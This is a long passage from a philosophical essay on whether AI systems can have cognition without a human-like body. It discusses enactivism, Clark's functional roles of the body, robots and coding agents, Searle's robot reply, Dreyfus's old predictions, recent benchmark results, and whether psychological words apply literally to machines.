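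Enactivists may have to give up less than Froese suggests. People could depend on lived experience to talk even if machines don't, just as human pianists listen to themselves and adjust their touch even though a player piano can perform a sonata without hearing a note. But enactivists would then need direct evidence of what experience contributes to human language, and could no longer argue that language is impossible without it. They would also lose the argument from relevance, which was the best reason to think that caring is part of reasoning.

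Defenders of embodiment have several other answers. One, from Froese's 2023 paper, is that the relevance in a model's answers comes from the people who wrote the training text. This explanation works well when a model writes a condolence letter, but less well when it devises a new algorithm, because nobody had written down which ideas would matter for the algorithm.

Another answer is that "competence" has several meanings. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* separates the ability to build grammatical sentences, the ability to pair forms with meanings, and the process by which a child comes to use language through its own experience. It suggests that the first two could be purely symbolic, while the third needs further mechanisms. LLMs could then have the competence that linguists usually describe, and we could still learn little about children by studying them. This is a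 defense of a theory of human language, and it gives no reason to deny that LLMs have cognition.

*Active inference goes to school* goes further and argues that embodied theories would lose very little even if LLMs were genuine cognitive agents, because the LLMs' understanding would still be based on human bodily experience. A theorist who argues this gives up the denial claim but keeps the difference claim.

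Macrine offers a way to resist Froese's first option. If human brains take fluent conversation as a sign of a self-maintaining creature, people will feel they are talking to a sense-maker whether or not they are. So Froese has good reason not to rely on how conversations with LLMs feel. But the competence he appeals to also shows up in tests and finished work, which people can check without talking to the model.

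Froese takes the first option, but his case for it has a gap. The competence of LLMs shows that they are sense-makers only if such competence requires sense-making, which the second option denies. He keeps the requirement because enactivism would suffer without it. That may persuade enactivists, but it gives other people no reason to think that LLMs make sense of anything.

The first option has its own problem. Enactivists explained sense-making through the needs of a precarious body, which is why they attributed it to the bacterium but not the thermostat. Froese describes LLMs as a new, non-biological form of sense-maker with a "distinctive, technologically-mediated embodiment", and invites enactivists to work out which parts of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. If a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings because it can starve, and a language model does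 so because it can hold a conversation, Froese needs to explain what the two have in common.

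## The reply that AI systems are embodied after all

Froese says that language models have a technologically mediated embodiment. He therefore rejects the statement that AI systems have no body of the required kind, which is one of the three that cannot all be true. Anyone who can defend Froese's claim can hold both that cognition requires a body and that AI systems have cognition. But the defence works only if what they call a body does what embodiment theorists wanted a body to do.

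Clark offers a definition to test. After his example of the three accountants, he lists what a body does for a thinker. He then proposes that, for the purposes of cognitive science, a body is whatever does these jobs:

- *Action*: it is where willed action first affects the world.
- *Sensing*: it is where sensing and acting meet, because people choose many of the movements that change what they sense.
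- *Offloading*: it lets a thinker hand work over to the surroundings, as when a card player sorts a hand by suit instead of remembering what is in it.
- *Stability*: it keeps some things fixed. A person's eyes stay the same distance apart, so the brain can take that distance for granted.

A body can also save its controller work. Clark describes factory robots that fit small parts together. A robot with rigid arms has to keep correcting its aim. If engineers put the arms on rubber mountings, the parts slide into place even when the aim is rough.

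Nothing on the list requires a body to be made of flesh, or even to be a single object. Clark accepts that a body could be scattered over several places or exist in a virtual world, and that one intelligence could have several bodies. He thinks research on operating machines remotely suggests that people feel present wherever they can move sensors at will and act on what they find. For example, someone on a ship who steers a robot along the seabed may come to feel that they are on the seabed, although their biological body is still on deck.

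### Three systems and four roles

Current AI systems fill these roles to very different extents.

| Role | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Puts words on a user's screen | Changes files and runs programs | Moves objects within its reach |
| Sensing | Can only ask the user | Opens files and reads test results | Gets new images as it moves |
| Offloading | Rereads its own earlier text | Keeps task lists and notes | Can rearrange objects and use added memory |
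| Stability | The conversation keeps its order | Files stay where they are between steps | Limbs and sensors keep fixed relations |

The chatbot hardly has a body by this standard, since the closest it comes to looking at something is asking a question. The coding agent meets the standard much better, because when it runs a test, its action determines what it reads next. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots*, a 1993 reply to Rodney Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments, and that research on complete agents doesn't need robots. These environments are real in the sense that matters here, because an agent can make lasting changes to them, such as deleting a file.

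Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare such an agent's stored notes to Otto's notebook. An agent exploring a maze, for example, can draw a map in a file and consult it, so it doesn't have to track every turn in its inner states. The map then belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone, as does the body, if there is one.

One objection is that tools only give the model more tokens. When an agent asks for a temperature reading, it gets back text like any other, so the world never seems to become part of its processing. But the format can't be the problem, because everything a brain learns about the world reaches it as nerve impulses or other bodily signals, whether it comes from the eyes or the skin. A critic could say instead that the files merely influence the agent's thinking without being part of it. That is the old dispute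 about Otto's notebook, which doesn't depend on tokens.

Van Duijn and colleagues raise a better doubt, about how much a model learns from acting. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on what "delete" means. But that feedback mostly stays in the text of the current task, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train the model on records of such tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the things it acts on.

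The robot in the table runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) contrasts this design with earlier ones that handled these functions separately. A more recent survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), cites Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a general-purpose robotics model that Google announced on 17 November 2026.

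*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a robot needs more than an installed large model to be embodied. On its account, the robot also needs a closed loop of perception, cognition and action, in which its shape, sensors and motors constrain its intelligence and it learns by exploring. Current robots partly meet this standard. People normally feel where their limbs are without deciding to, but a robot's sense of its own joints is treated as a design question in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026). Engineers are also still adding memory to robots, as in *MEM* (2026).

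Other researchers, some of whom both papers cite, train a single model to control robots of different shapes. This fits Clark's idea of one intelligence with several bodies, but it fits body-centrism badly, because if the same model can work with different kinds of arm, its way of thinking presumably doesn't depend much on any of them.

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) uses the term "external embodiment" for perceiving, planning and acting in a physical or virtual space, and finds that tests so far have focused on it. Theorists such as Stapleton, who stress hunger, pain and the state of the organs, will say these tests leave out the most important part of having a body.

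### Does a thermostat have a body?

If acting on an environment is enough for embodiment, a thermostat is embodied too, since it responds to a room's temperature and changes it. In *On Bots and Bacteria*, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues define a system X as embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some possible states of E could disturb X and some possible states of X could disturb E. The thermostat meets this definition, and even a stone in a stream does, because the water can shift the stone and the stone diverts the water.

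Quick and colleagues admit that embodiment in this sense doesn't guarantee any interesting interaction. They want to measure embodiment by degree, for instance by how much can pass between a system and its environment and how complex their interaction is. The definition is meant partly to cover software as well as physical bodies. They were developing a program called Phenomorph that moved between web pages roughly as *E. coli* moves through water, with keywords in place of sugar. The keywords on a page affected how likely the program was to keep going instead of changing direction at random. It responded to pages in varied ways, but it couldn't yet home in on keywords as the bacterium does on sugar.

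A scale of this kind would put a robot well above a chatbot, and probably a cat well above the robot. But it wouldn't measure cognition. A wind turbine exchanges a great deal with the air around it, in very complicated ways, and nobody thinks it reasons.

Clark's definition excludes the thermostat because it requires more than interaction. The thermostat has no mental work to offload onto the room, and it doesn't switch on the heating at will. But this requirement makes the definition a poor test of whether something thinks. For Clark, a body is what fills these roles in an intelligent organisation, so we would have to know that a system was intelligent before we could say that it had a body. A defender of AI therefore can't use a coding agent's "body" to prove that the agent thinks, and a critic who accepts the definition can't use a chatbot's lack of a body to prove that it doesn't.

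### Bodies made of text and people

Language models work with concepts that come from people with hands and eyes, who divided the physical world into doors, chairs and cups and wrote about them. Some people therefore say that models are embodied in a world of text. But a world of text is an environment, and a body is what a creature uses to deal with its environment. A model also has little effect on this environment. When you move a chair, it stays where you put it, but a model's replies don't change the text it learned from.

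In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) see no reason why movement through space should be more informative than other kinds of action, except for problems that involve space. They say a language model would have a linguistic counterpart of embodiment if it helped determine how people use language, rather than merely following existing usage. Models may be starting to do this, since people read model output and may pick up some of its phrases.

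In *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?*, a post on the Donders blog, Siddharth Chaturvedi grants that chatbots have no bodies of their own but argues that they act through ours, which he calls "proxy embodiment". A user follows a chatbot's suggestion and changes something in the world, and the change eventually shows up in the next model's training data. Users thus serve as the chatbot's senses and limbs. Chaturvedi argues that this loop between acting and sensing counts even though it is slow, and says critics assume that the two must happen at about the same pace.

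The bigger problem is that the result never reaches the model that gave the advice, because the new data train its successor. A single conversation allows a faster loop. A chatbot might suggest cleaning the filter of a washing machine, and the user might report ten minutes later that the machine still leaks. The same model receives this result, but the user decided whether to clean the filter. Clark says that we inhabit our bodies, instead of laboriously operating them, because we control them so fluently. A chatbot has no such control over its users, so they aren't its body, just as a friend you talk through a repair on the phone isn't yours.

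Chaturvedi also asks what now counts as inside the Chinese Room. People who write the prompts, act on the answers and supply the training data might be in the room with the machine, helping to produce the meaning. If so, the thinker may be the person and the chatbot together, and that pair has a body because the person does. But this doesn't show that the chatbot itself has a body or that it thinks on its own.

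Noller likewise treats language models as part of a shared human practice, in which they help shape people's purposes and norms. He calls them "linguistic enactors" because they take part by responding in language, not by sensing and moving. He agrees with the critics that AI is not embodied, and disagrees only about how much that rules out.

### The robot reply

Among AI systems, robots have the best claim to a body. In 1980, long before language models could control robots, Searle considered the "robot reply" to his Chinese Room. According to this reply, if engineers put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, the program's symbols will be connected with the things they stand for, and the robot could eventually understand them. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's answer and describe two extensions of it.

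Searle observes that anyone who gives this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols, but he says the robot's body wouldn't help. The camera would bring the man in the room more symbols, and some of the symbols he passed out would move the robot's limbs, but he would understand no more than before. One can object, as with the original room, that the man was never the one who had to understand.

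Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, traces what happens inside a robot:

1. Sensors turn light, heat or pressure into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers.
2. A program computes new numbers from them.
3. Motors turn the new numbers into movement.

The program works only at the middle step, where it handles numbers and never the world itself. Lerchner calls the belief that processing such numbers could produce a subject with experiences the "transduction fallacy". He says that connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into the atmosphere. He applies the same argument to newer robots that go straight from sensor readings to movements without human-readable symbols. Their chips still compute with numbers, he argues, and those numbers count as symbols only because people have decided what each physical state stands for.

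But eyes also convert light into signals, and the rest of the brain works only with those signals. If conversion cut a robot off from the world, it would cut people off too. Lerchner answers that human experience comes from the physical and metabolic make-up of a living organism, not from processing information. That may be true, but then his argument depends on the robot's lack of a metabolism, not on the conversion of light into numbers.

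Lerchner also accepts that sensors and motors solve part of the grounding problem, because they link a robot's symbols to things outside it. His main conclusion is about consciousness, so one could accept it and still believe that robots reason. But he goes further in claiming that nobody can have a genuine concept of red without having experienced red. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a reply to Lerchner, quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that this claim risks settling the question by definition. The blind adults who reasoned about colour much as sighted people do are also a difficulty for the claim, because they had other experiences to draw on but none of colour.

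According to the same reply, AI agents have moved from simulation to action. A simulated storm gets no one wet, but a robot that closes its gripper on a cup really picks it up. Lerchner can accept this, because he thinks the voltages in the chip move the gripper and the meaning of the symbols contributes nothing. A better response is that simulating some processes is the same as carrying them out. A simulated addition produces a real sum, and reasoning may be more like addition than like a storm. Lerchner would say that the result is a sum only because someone reads it that way. However, a robot that miscounts the stairs falls whether or not anyone is reading its numbers.

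### Living parts and grown senses

Nasuto and Bishop extend Searle's answer to what they call "tin-can robotics". Engineers make the parts of an ordinary robot and join them together, so it is only weakly embodied. A strongly embodied system would produce and maintain its own materials, structure and control processes. They say a robot that doesn't do this has no stake in what happens to it, and that adding sensors won't give it one.

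They support this with a robot controlled by living tissue. Nasuto and colleagues grew a network of rat brain cells on an array of electrodes and connected it to a small vehicle. The cells received signals from the vehicle's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no sign of understanding or of agency of its own, and conclude that it lacked the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment suggests that adding living cells to a machine isn't enough to make it think. It's weaker evidence that the missing ingredient was metabolism, because the system also lacked most of a rat's brain, and a dish of rat neurons probably wouldn't understand much in any arrangement.

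Beaulieu and Kriegman have a similar complaint about robots. A phone can display urgent warnings as its battery runs down, but if it "dies", it will work fine once someone charges it. They think being embodied means continually negotiating the design, function and survival of one's own body. On this view, a program that never moves through space could be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

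They think some nonliving things can do this too. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for growth to those whose output was somewhat sensitive to sound. The circuits formed a structure that responded to vibration, though nobody had designed a sensor for it. By contrast, they say, an image classifier will never develop a sense of temperature unless someone designs one. That is less clearly true of a coding agent, which could write a program to read its computer's temperature sensor. But the agent would only have found a new use for a sensor that somebody else built and installed.

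If a critic defines the body by its roles, whether an AI system has a body is a matter of degree, and engineers can change the degree. The objection that AI has no body is reasonable for a chatbot without tools, weaker for a coding agent, and weaker still for a robot that senses its joints and remembers what it did yesterday. The critic has to say which role a particular system fails to fill and which ability it lacks as a result. A critic who defines the body by metabolism doesn't have to do this, because better cameras and hands wouldn't give a system a metabolism. But that critic would then have to say that putting a chatbot's model in a robot, and letting it learn from everything it touches, brings it no closer to thinking.

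## What remains of the critique if AI processing is called cognition

Few critics want to say that a robot could learn from everything it touches and come no closer to thinking. If they therefore agree to call AI processing cognition, they have to give up the claim that AI has no cognition, but they can still argue that AI cognition differs from ours, or falls short of it, because AI has no body.

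Critics can still say that AI cognition differs from human cognition, but that alone is uninformative because any two thinkers differ in some way. To make the claim informative, a critic has to name a process that differs, say what effect the difference has, and show that the lack of a body causes it. Studies of how models add have identified a process that differs, since a model that places numbers along a helix isn't adding as schoolchildren do. But the model usually gets the same answers, and there is no obvious reason to attribute its method to the lack of a body.

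*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes looking for differences that matter by scoring an AI agent on its whole run at a task, not only on whether it succeeds. The scores cover how well the agent responds to context, keeps track of facts over time, combines information from its tools, changes strategy after feedback and monitors its own progress. Two agents that complete the same number of tasks could score differently, and the differences should predict where each will fail. For example, an experimenter might make a tool return an error and watch whether the agent repeats the same command or tries something else.

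A critic could compare two models with the same design and the same amount of training, only one of which had learned partly by controlling a robot. If they failed in different ways, the critic would have some reason to attribute the difference to the body.

### What it means to say that a model doesn't understand "heavy"

People sometimes say that a language model doesn't understand what "heavy" means. That sentence can express any of the three claims:

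- *Difference*: a model's understanding of "heavy" comes from how people write about weight, while a person's also comes from the effort of lifting things.
- *Shortfall*: because a model has never lifted anything, it will fail at some tasks that involve weight, such as telling from a photograph whether a chain is carrying a load.
- *Denial*: because a model has never lifted anything, nothing it does with the word "heavy" is understanding.

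Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer some help in telling such claims apart in *Machine understanding* (2026). They ask anyone who says that a system does or doesn't understand something to specify which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. A model with internet access is a different system from the model alone, and knowing that pianos are heavier than violins is different from knowing how a piano feels to lift. They then distinguish accounts that base understanding on what is inside a system from accounts that base it on what the system can do. Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history or its conscious experience.

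In one of their examples, two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks up recorded distances and gets 83 per cent of the answers right. The second calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76 per cent right, because the formula ignores air resistance, but only this program represents how distance depends on time. Which program understands falling better depends on whether understanding is a matter of performance or inner structure.

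The difference claim about "heavy" is mostly about inner structure. Researchers could look for states in a model that track weight, alter them, and see whether its answers about lifting and carrying change. They would also need evidence that people's concept of weight depends on having lifted things. Models' ratings of words for bodily actions often differ from people's, which fits the difference claim but doesn't show which part of the concept is missing.

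The shortfall claim is easier to test. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions about pictures. One question shows a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, so they are. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. This looks like the failure the critic predicted.

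But the same models also said that two more books wouldn't fit on a shelf that had room for them, and took an aircraft's crew for visitors. Those mistakes have nothing to do with weight, so the models may simply be misreading the pictures. Researchers could check by describing the ploughing scene in words. A model that answers the written version correctly knows enough about loads and has trouble seeing the chain. (Elorian, an AI company, presumably chose its examples because models get them wrong, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.)

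Test scores don't bear directly on the denial claim. Its supporters must give a reason to accept one of the extra requirements, either a history of lifting things or the feeling of strain. Human cases help a little in judging these requirements. Astronomers understand that neutron stars are heavy, although nobody has lifted one. A critic can reply that astronomers first learned about weight by lifting ordinary objects. A harder case for the critic would be someone who had never been able to lift anything and had learned about weight from other people. If that person could tell you which shelf was likely to break, it would be odd to insist that they didn't understand "heavy" at all.

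### What Dreyfus thought computers couldn't do

Some of the critics' claims that AI falls short are old enough to check. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that only beings with bodies are capable of complex pattern recognition. He started from the idea that people perceive the whole first, and that this affects how the details look. A hazy layer on an apple looks like moisture if you think the apple is fresh, and like dust if you think it is wax. Listeners hear the same sound as different parts of a word depending on what they expect the speaker to mean.

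Dreyfus thought that such expectations depend on bodily skills, like those of a dancer who no longer has to think about the steps. A computer had to start from separate details and combine them by rules. The speech programs of the time could tell apart between 20 and 100 sound patterns before their performance collapsed. Dreyfus concluded that nobody knew how to begin making a general dictation machine and that further progress was unlikely. He was also pessimistic about robots, because a computer playing ping-pong would have to finish a great many calculations before the ball arrived. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already made fun of an earlier version of the ping-pong argument.

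Phones now take dictation, and in 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, though it lost to all the advanced players. The robot has an arm and cameras, so it isn't evidence that a body is unnecessary, but Dreyfus was also pessimistic about digitally controlled robots. In the teaching slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed four areas in which Dreyfus had said that AI was stagnating. He judged that neural networks now outperformed people at game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not at problem solving. Problem solving no longer looks like a safe exception. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention in *Humanity's First Exam* that a Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal level in 2025 at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams.

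Dreyfus was largely right about perception. Modern speech recognition uses expectations about the rest of the sentence to interpret a sound. But the networks that do this learned their expectations from recordings and text, without having bodies.

In Dreyfus's defence, he was writing about programs that followed explicit rules, and those programs did fail. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) had said that two of the four types of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, although they run on ordinary digital chips. But if a different method was enough, the older programs failed because they couldn't learn from examples, not because they had no body.

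### Common sense and unfamiliar problems

In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) blamed the failure on the problem of common-sense knowledge. SimpleBench is a current test of common sense. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions, including some trick questions and many that involve space, time or social situations. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent.

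OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 41.7 per cent on SimpleBench. The best model listed in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4 per cent. Claude Fable later scored 81.9 per cent, and the website Tabbit reports 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The human average comes from nine people and is rather imprecise, so it is fairest to say that the best models now do about as well as people on these questions.

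ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar grid game by acting and watching what happens. When the test came out in 2026, the blog Lao Guo's Learning Space reported that people had solved all of its more than 150 puzzles, while the best model scored 0.37 per cent. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

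Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic also makes, had scored only 2.82 per cent in October. Neither Claude model has a body, so embodiment can't explain the gap between 98 per cent and 3. Blaming the early scores on disembodiment would therefore have been a mistake, although the puzzles require the kind of exploration that embodiment theorists consider important. The puzzles don't involve weight, friction or balance, so the scores don't show how well the models would handle real objects.

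Recent critics often make broader claims. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* lists embodiment as one of four things people need besides language for achievements such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. It attributes the current limits of chatbots to their lack of embodiment and apparent lack of awareness. This explanation is hard to check without knowing which achievement would prove it wrong.

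Bakshi (2026) is more careful in *What General Intelligence Requires*, which proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, including grounding, and makes five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would count against it. Naming that result in advance helps because a critic whose prediction fails could otherwise move on to the next difficult test. Results may come soon, since Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

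### Failures that remain

Models still get some questions wrong that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.

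Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the models lack an ability they seemed to have, but it does matter for a robot in a kitchen, which has to be right many times in a row.

Failures of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. An embodiment theorist could explain this by saying that people learn to see by moving around and handling things, while models mostly learn from pictures that somebody else took. Alternatively, the models might lose too much detail when they convert an image into tokens. If the theorist is right, training on what a robot sees as it moves should help more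 than training on the same number of ordinary photographs.

Epoch AI found a different weakness with the card game Earthborne Rangers. It had models play part of the game 10 or 30 times, gave them the rulebook, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. These aren't the newest models, so the result may not hold for newer ones. But learning from experience is one of Ma and Narayanan's conditions for intelligence, and the failure is serious. It is also poor evidence for the embodiment critique, because improving at a card game depends little on having a body.

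### Banning the word "cognition"

Two people could agree about all of these results and still disagree about whether AI has cognition. One way to find out whether they disagree about anything else is to forbid them to use the word "cognition" or a substitute such as "real thinking". The philosopher David Chalmers recommended this test in 2011 for disputes that might be merely verbal. If the two people can still state their disagreement, it is about more than the word. Otherwise, they are probably arguing about what to call something.

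An enactivist who denies that AI has cognition might instead say that nothing is at stake for a language model, and an opponent might say that the model draws correct conclusions from information it hasn't seen before. Both claims could be true, and each person could accept the other's. Upreti and colleagues take a similar approach, although they use the word "cognitive" in their title. They measure what agents do over a long task and leave open whether the agents understand anything.

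Some disagreements remain despite the ban. The two may expect different results from the next model, or disagree about whether its inner states represent weight or only track which words go together. They may also disagree about whether a system with nothing at stake could keep picking out what is relevant as problems become less familiar. That last question is a good replacement for the original because it connects the enactivist's theory to something researchers can observe.

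The speakers might also agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how to classify it. An enactivist will point out that classification can matter, since biologists learned something when they grouped whales with mammals. But then the dispute is about which grouping explains more, and the enactivist has to show that grouping mathematicians with bacteria explains more about reasoning than grouping mathematicians with machines that prove theorems.

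### Do psychological words mean the same thing for machines?

Banning the word works for an argument between two people, but scientists still need words for what AI systems do. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that psychological words keep their ordinary reference when biologists use them for other living things. We first learned about vision from our own case, but nobody thinks a mantis shrimp sees only metaphorically because its eyes are so unlike ours. Figdor thinks the same holds for words such as "decide", so a biologist who says that a fruit fly decided is saying something literally true or false. She adds that only present evidence limits such words to living things, and that progress in AI may well remove the limit.

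The main alternative is that "decide" refers to something separate and weaker in fruit flies. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, asks for a non-circular reason to treat the human version as the full one. She points out that a mathematical model of human decision-making, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, also fits the flies' behaviour.

In *Why I am not a literalist*, Drayson (2020) objects that Figdor relies on a controversial interpretation of scientific models. Even if Figdor were right about the science, Drayson argues, it wouldn't follow that the words are changing as radically as she says. One equation can describe very different things. Exponential decay, for example, fits both a radioactive sample and, roughly, the froth on a beer. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that Figdor's emphasis on similarity may hide important differences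 between organisms.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, think that borrowing words between AI and brain science causes trouble. AI researchers took "learning", "attention" and "hallucination" from the study of minds, while brain scientists took "encoding" and "information processing" from computing, which makes it natural to think of computers as minds and brains as computers. Floridi and Nobre consider the resemblance between the two kinds of attention superficial. In a language model, attention is a calculation that gives different weights to different parts of the text, whereas in psychology it is how a creature prioritizes signals that matter for what it is doing.

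They hope that people will eventually treat such words as they treat "horsepower". James Watt measured the work of mine horses to help sell steam engines, and nobody infers from the word that an engine has the parts of a horse. But this example supports Figdor at least as well. An engine of one horsepower does work at the rate Watt assigned to a horse, 550 foot-pounds per second, so the two share that property completely even though they differ in almost everything else.

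Each word applied to both people and machines needs to be checked separately. "Attention" probably refers to a different thing in each, but "inference" might refer to the same thing in both, if it means reaching a conclusion because it follows from the information one has.

Other writers prefer new terms. According to Freire and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul propose saying that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without the grounded, conceptual understanding people have. Goddu and colleagues replied that even this term goes too far, because LLMs "don't know anything" in the human sense.

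A new term is useful if it comes with a prediction. Someone who says that a model has only instrumental knowledge of weight should be able to say which questions about weight it will get wrong. Otherwise, the term only labels the machine's version as inferior. The term would also cover much of what people know. Many people know that aspirin helps with a headache but couldn't explain how.

### When a theory gives an odd result

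Using ordinary words like "belief" for AI has consequences that many people find strange. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that people think in an inner language, and the paper argues that language agents meet his conditions, with English as their inner language. If their beliefs are sentences in a file, it seems to follow that you could give an agent a new belief by editing the file, and that copying the agent 60 times would produce 60 more believers.

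There are three ways to react to a result like this:

1. *Keep the theory and deny the case.* The theory is right about people, but language agents differ from people in some way that matters, so it doesn't apply to them.
2. *Give up the theory.* If it implies that a text file can hold beliefs, it was probably wrong about people's beliefs too.
3. *Accept the odd result.* Beliefs turn out to be things that someone can edit and copy.

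Embodiment critics usually choose the first option. *AI Wellbeing* allows this for psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from scientific psychology, because language agents differ so much from people internally. The choice is reasonable if that difference already mattered in the theory. A critic who adds a body requirement only after the theory leads to an unwelcome conclusion has changed the theory, and needs a reason for doing so that is independent of AI.

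The oddness itself is fairly weak evidence. Psychologists have given people false memories of childhood events by suggesting that the events happened, which is also a strange way to acquire a belief. Copying is harder to dismiss, because nothing like it happens to people and our ordinary ways of counting thinkers don't cover it. But being unsure how many thinkers there are doesn't show that there are none.

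### What depends on the choice

If cognitive scientists count AI processing as cognition, a general theory of cognition has to cover it, and they can compare animals with a thinker that has no body. But they may mistake a system that only superficially resembles the human mind for a model of it. Floridi and Nobre suspect that comparing children's language with that of LLMs distracts scientists from more relevant questions. If cognitive scientists don't count AI processing as cognition, they can treat a language model's success as irrelevant to their theories, as someone who studies how birds fly can ignore balloons, but they may never find out which of those theories apply only to animals.

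Calling AI processing cognition doesn't determine whether AI is conscious. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure, and point out that evidence of agency isn't automatically evidence of experience. They also distinguish competence at moral questions from being something that others can wrong. A model might give you good advice about a moral dilemma even if you have no moral obligations to it.

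In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth links moral status to consciousness. Cognition alone seems a poor basis for moral status, even for people who think that cognition requires a living body. Enactivists attribute cognition to bacteria, but presumably don't think it is wrong to kill them with antibiotics. Desires complicate this a little, because some philosophers think that your life goes well when you get what you want, whether or not you feel anything. On that view, an AI system with real desires could be better or worse off. But a system could reason without wanting anything, so the critic can call its processing cognition and leave open whether the system can be better or worse off.
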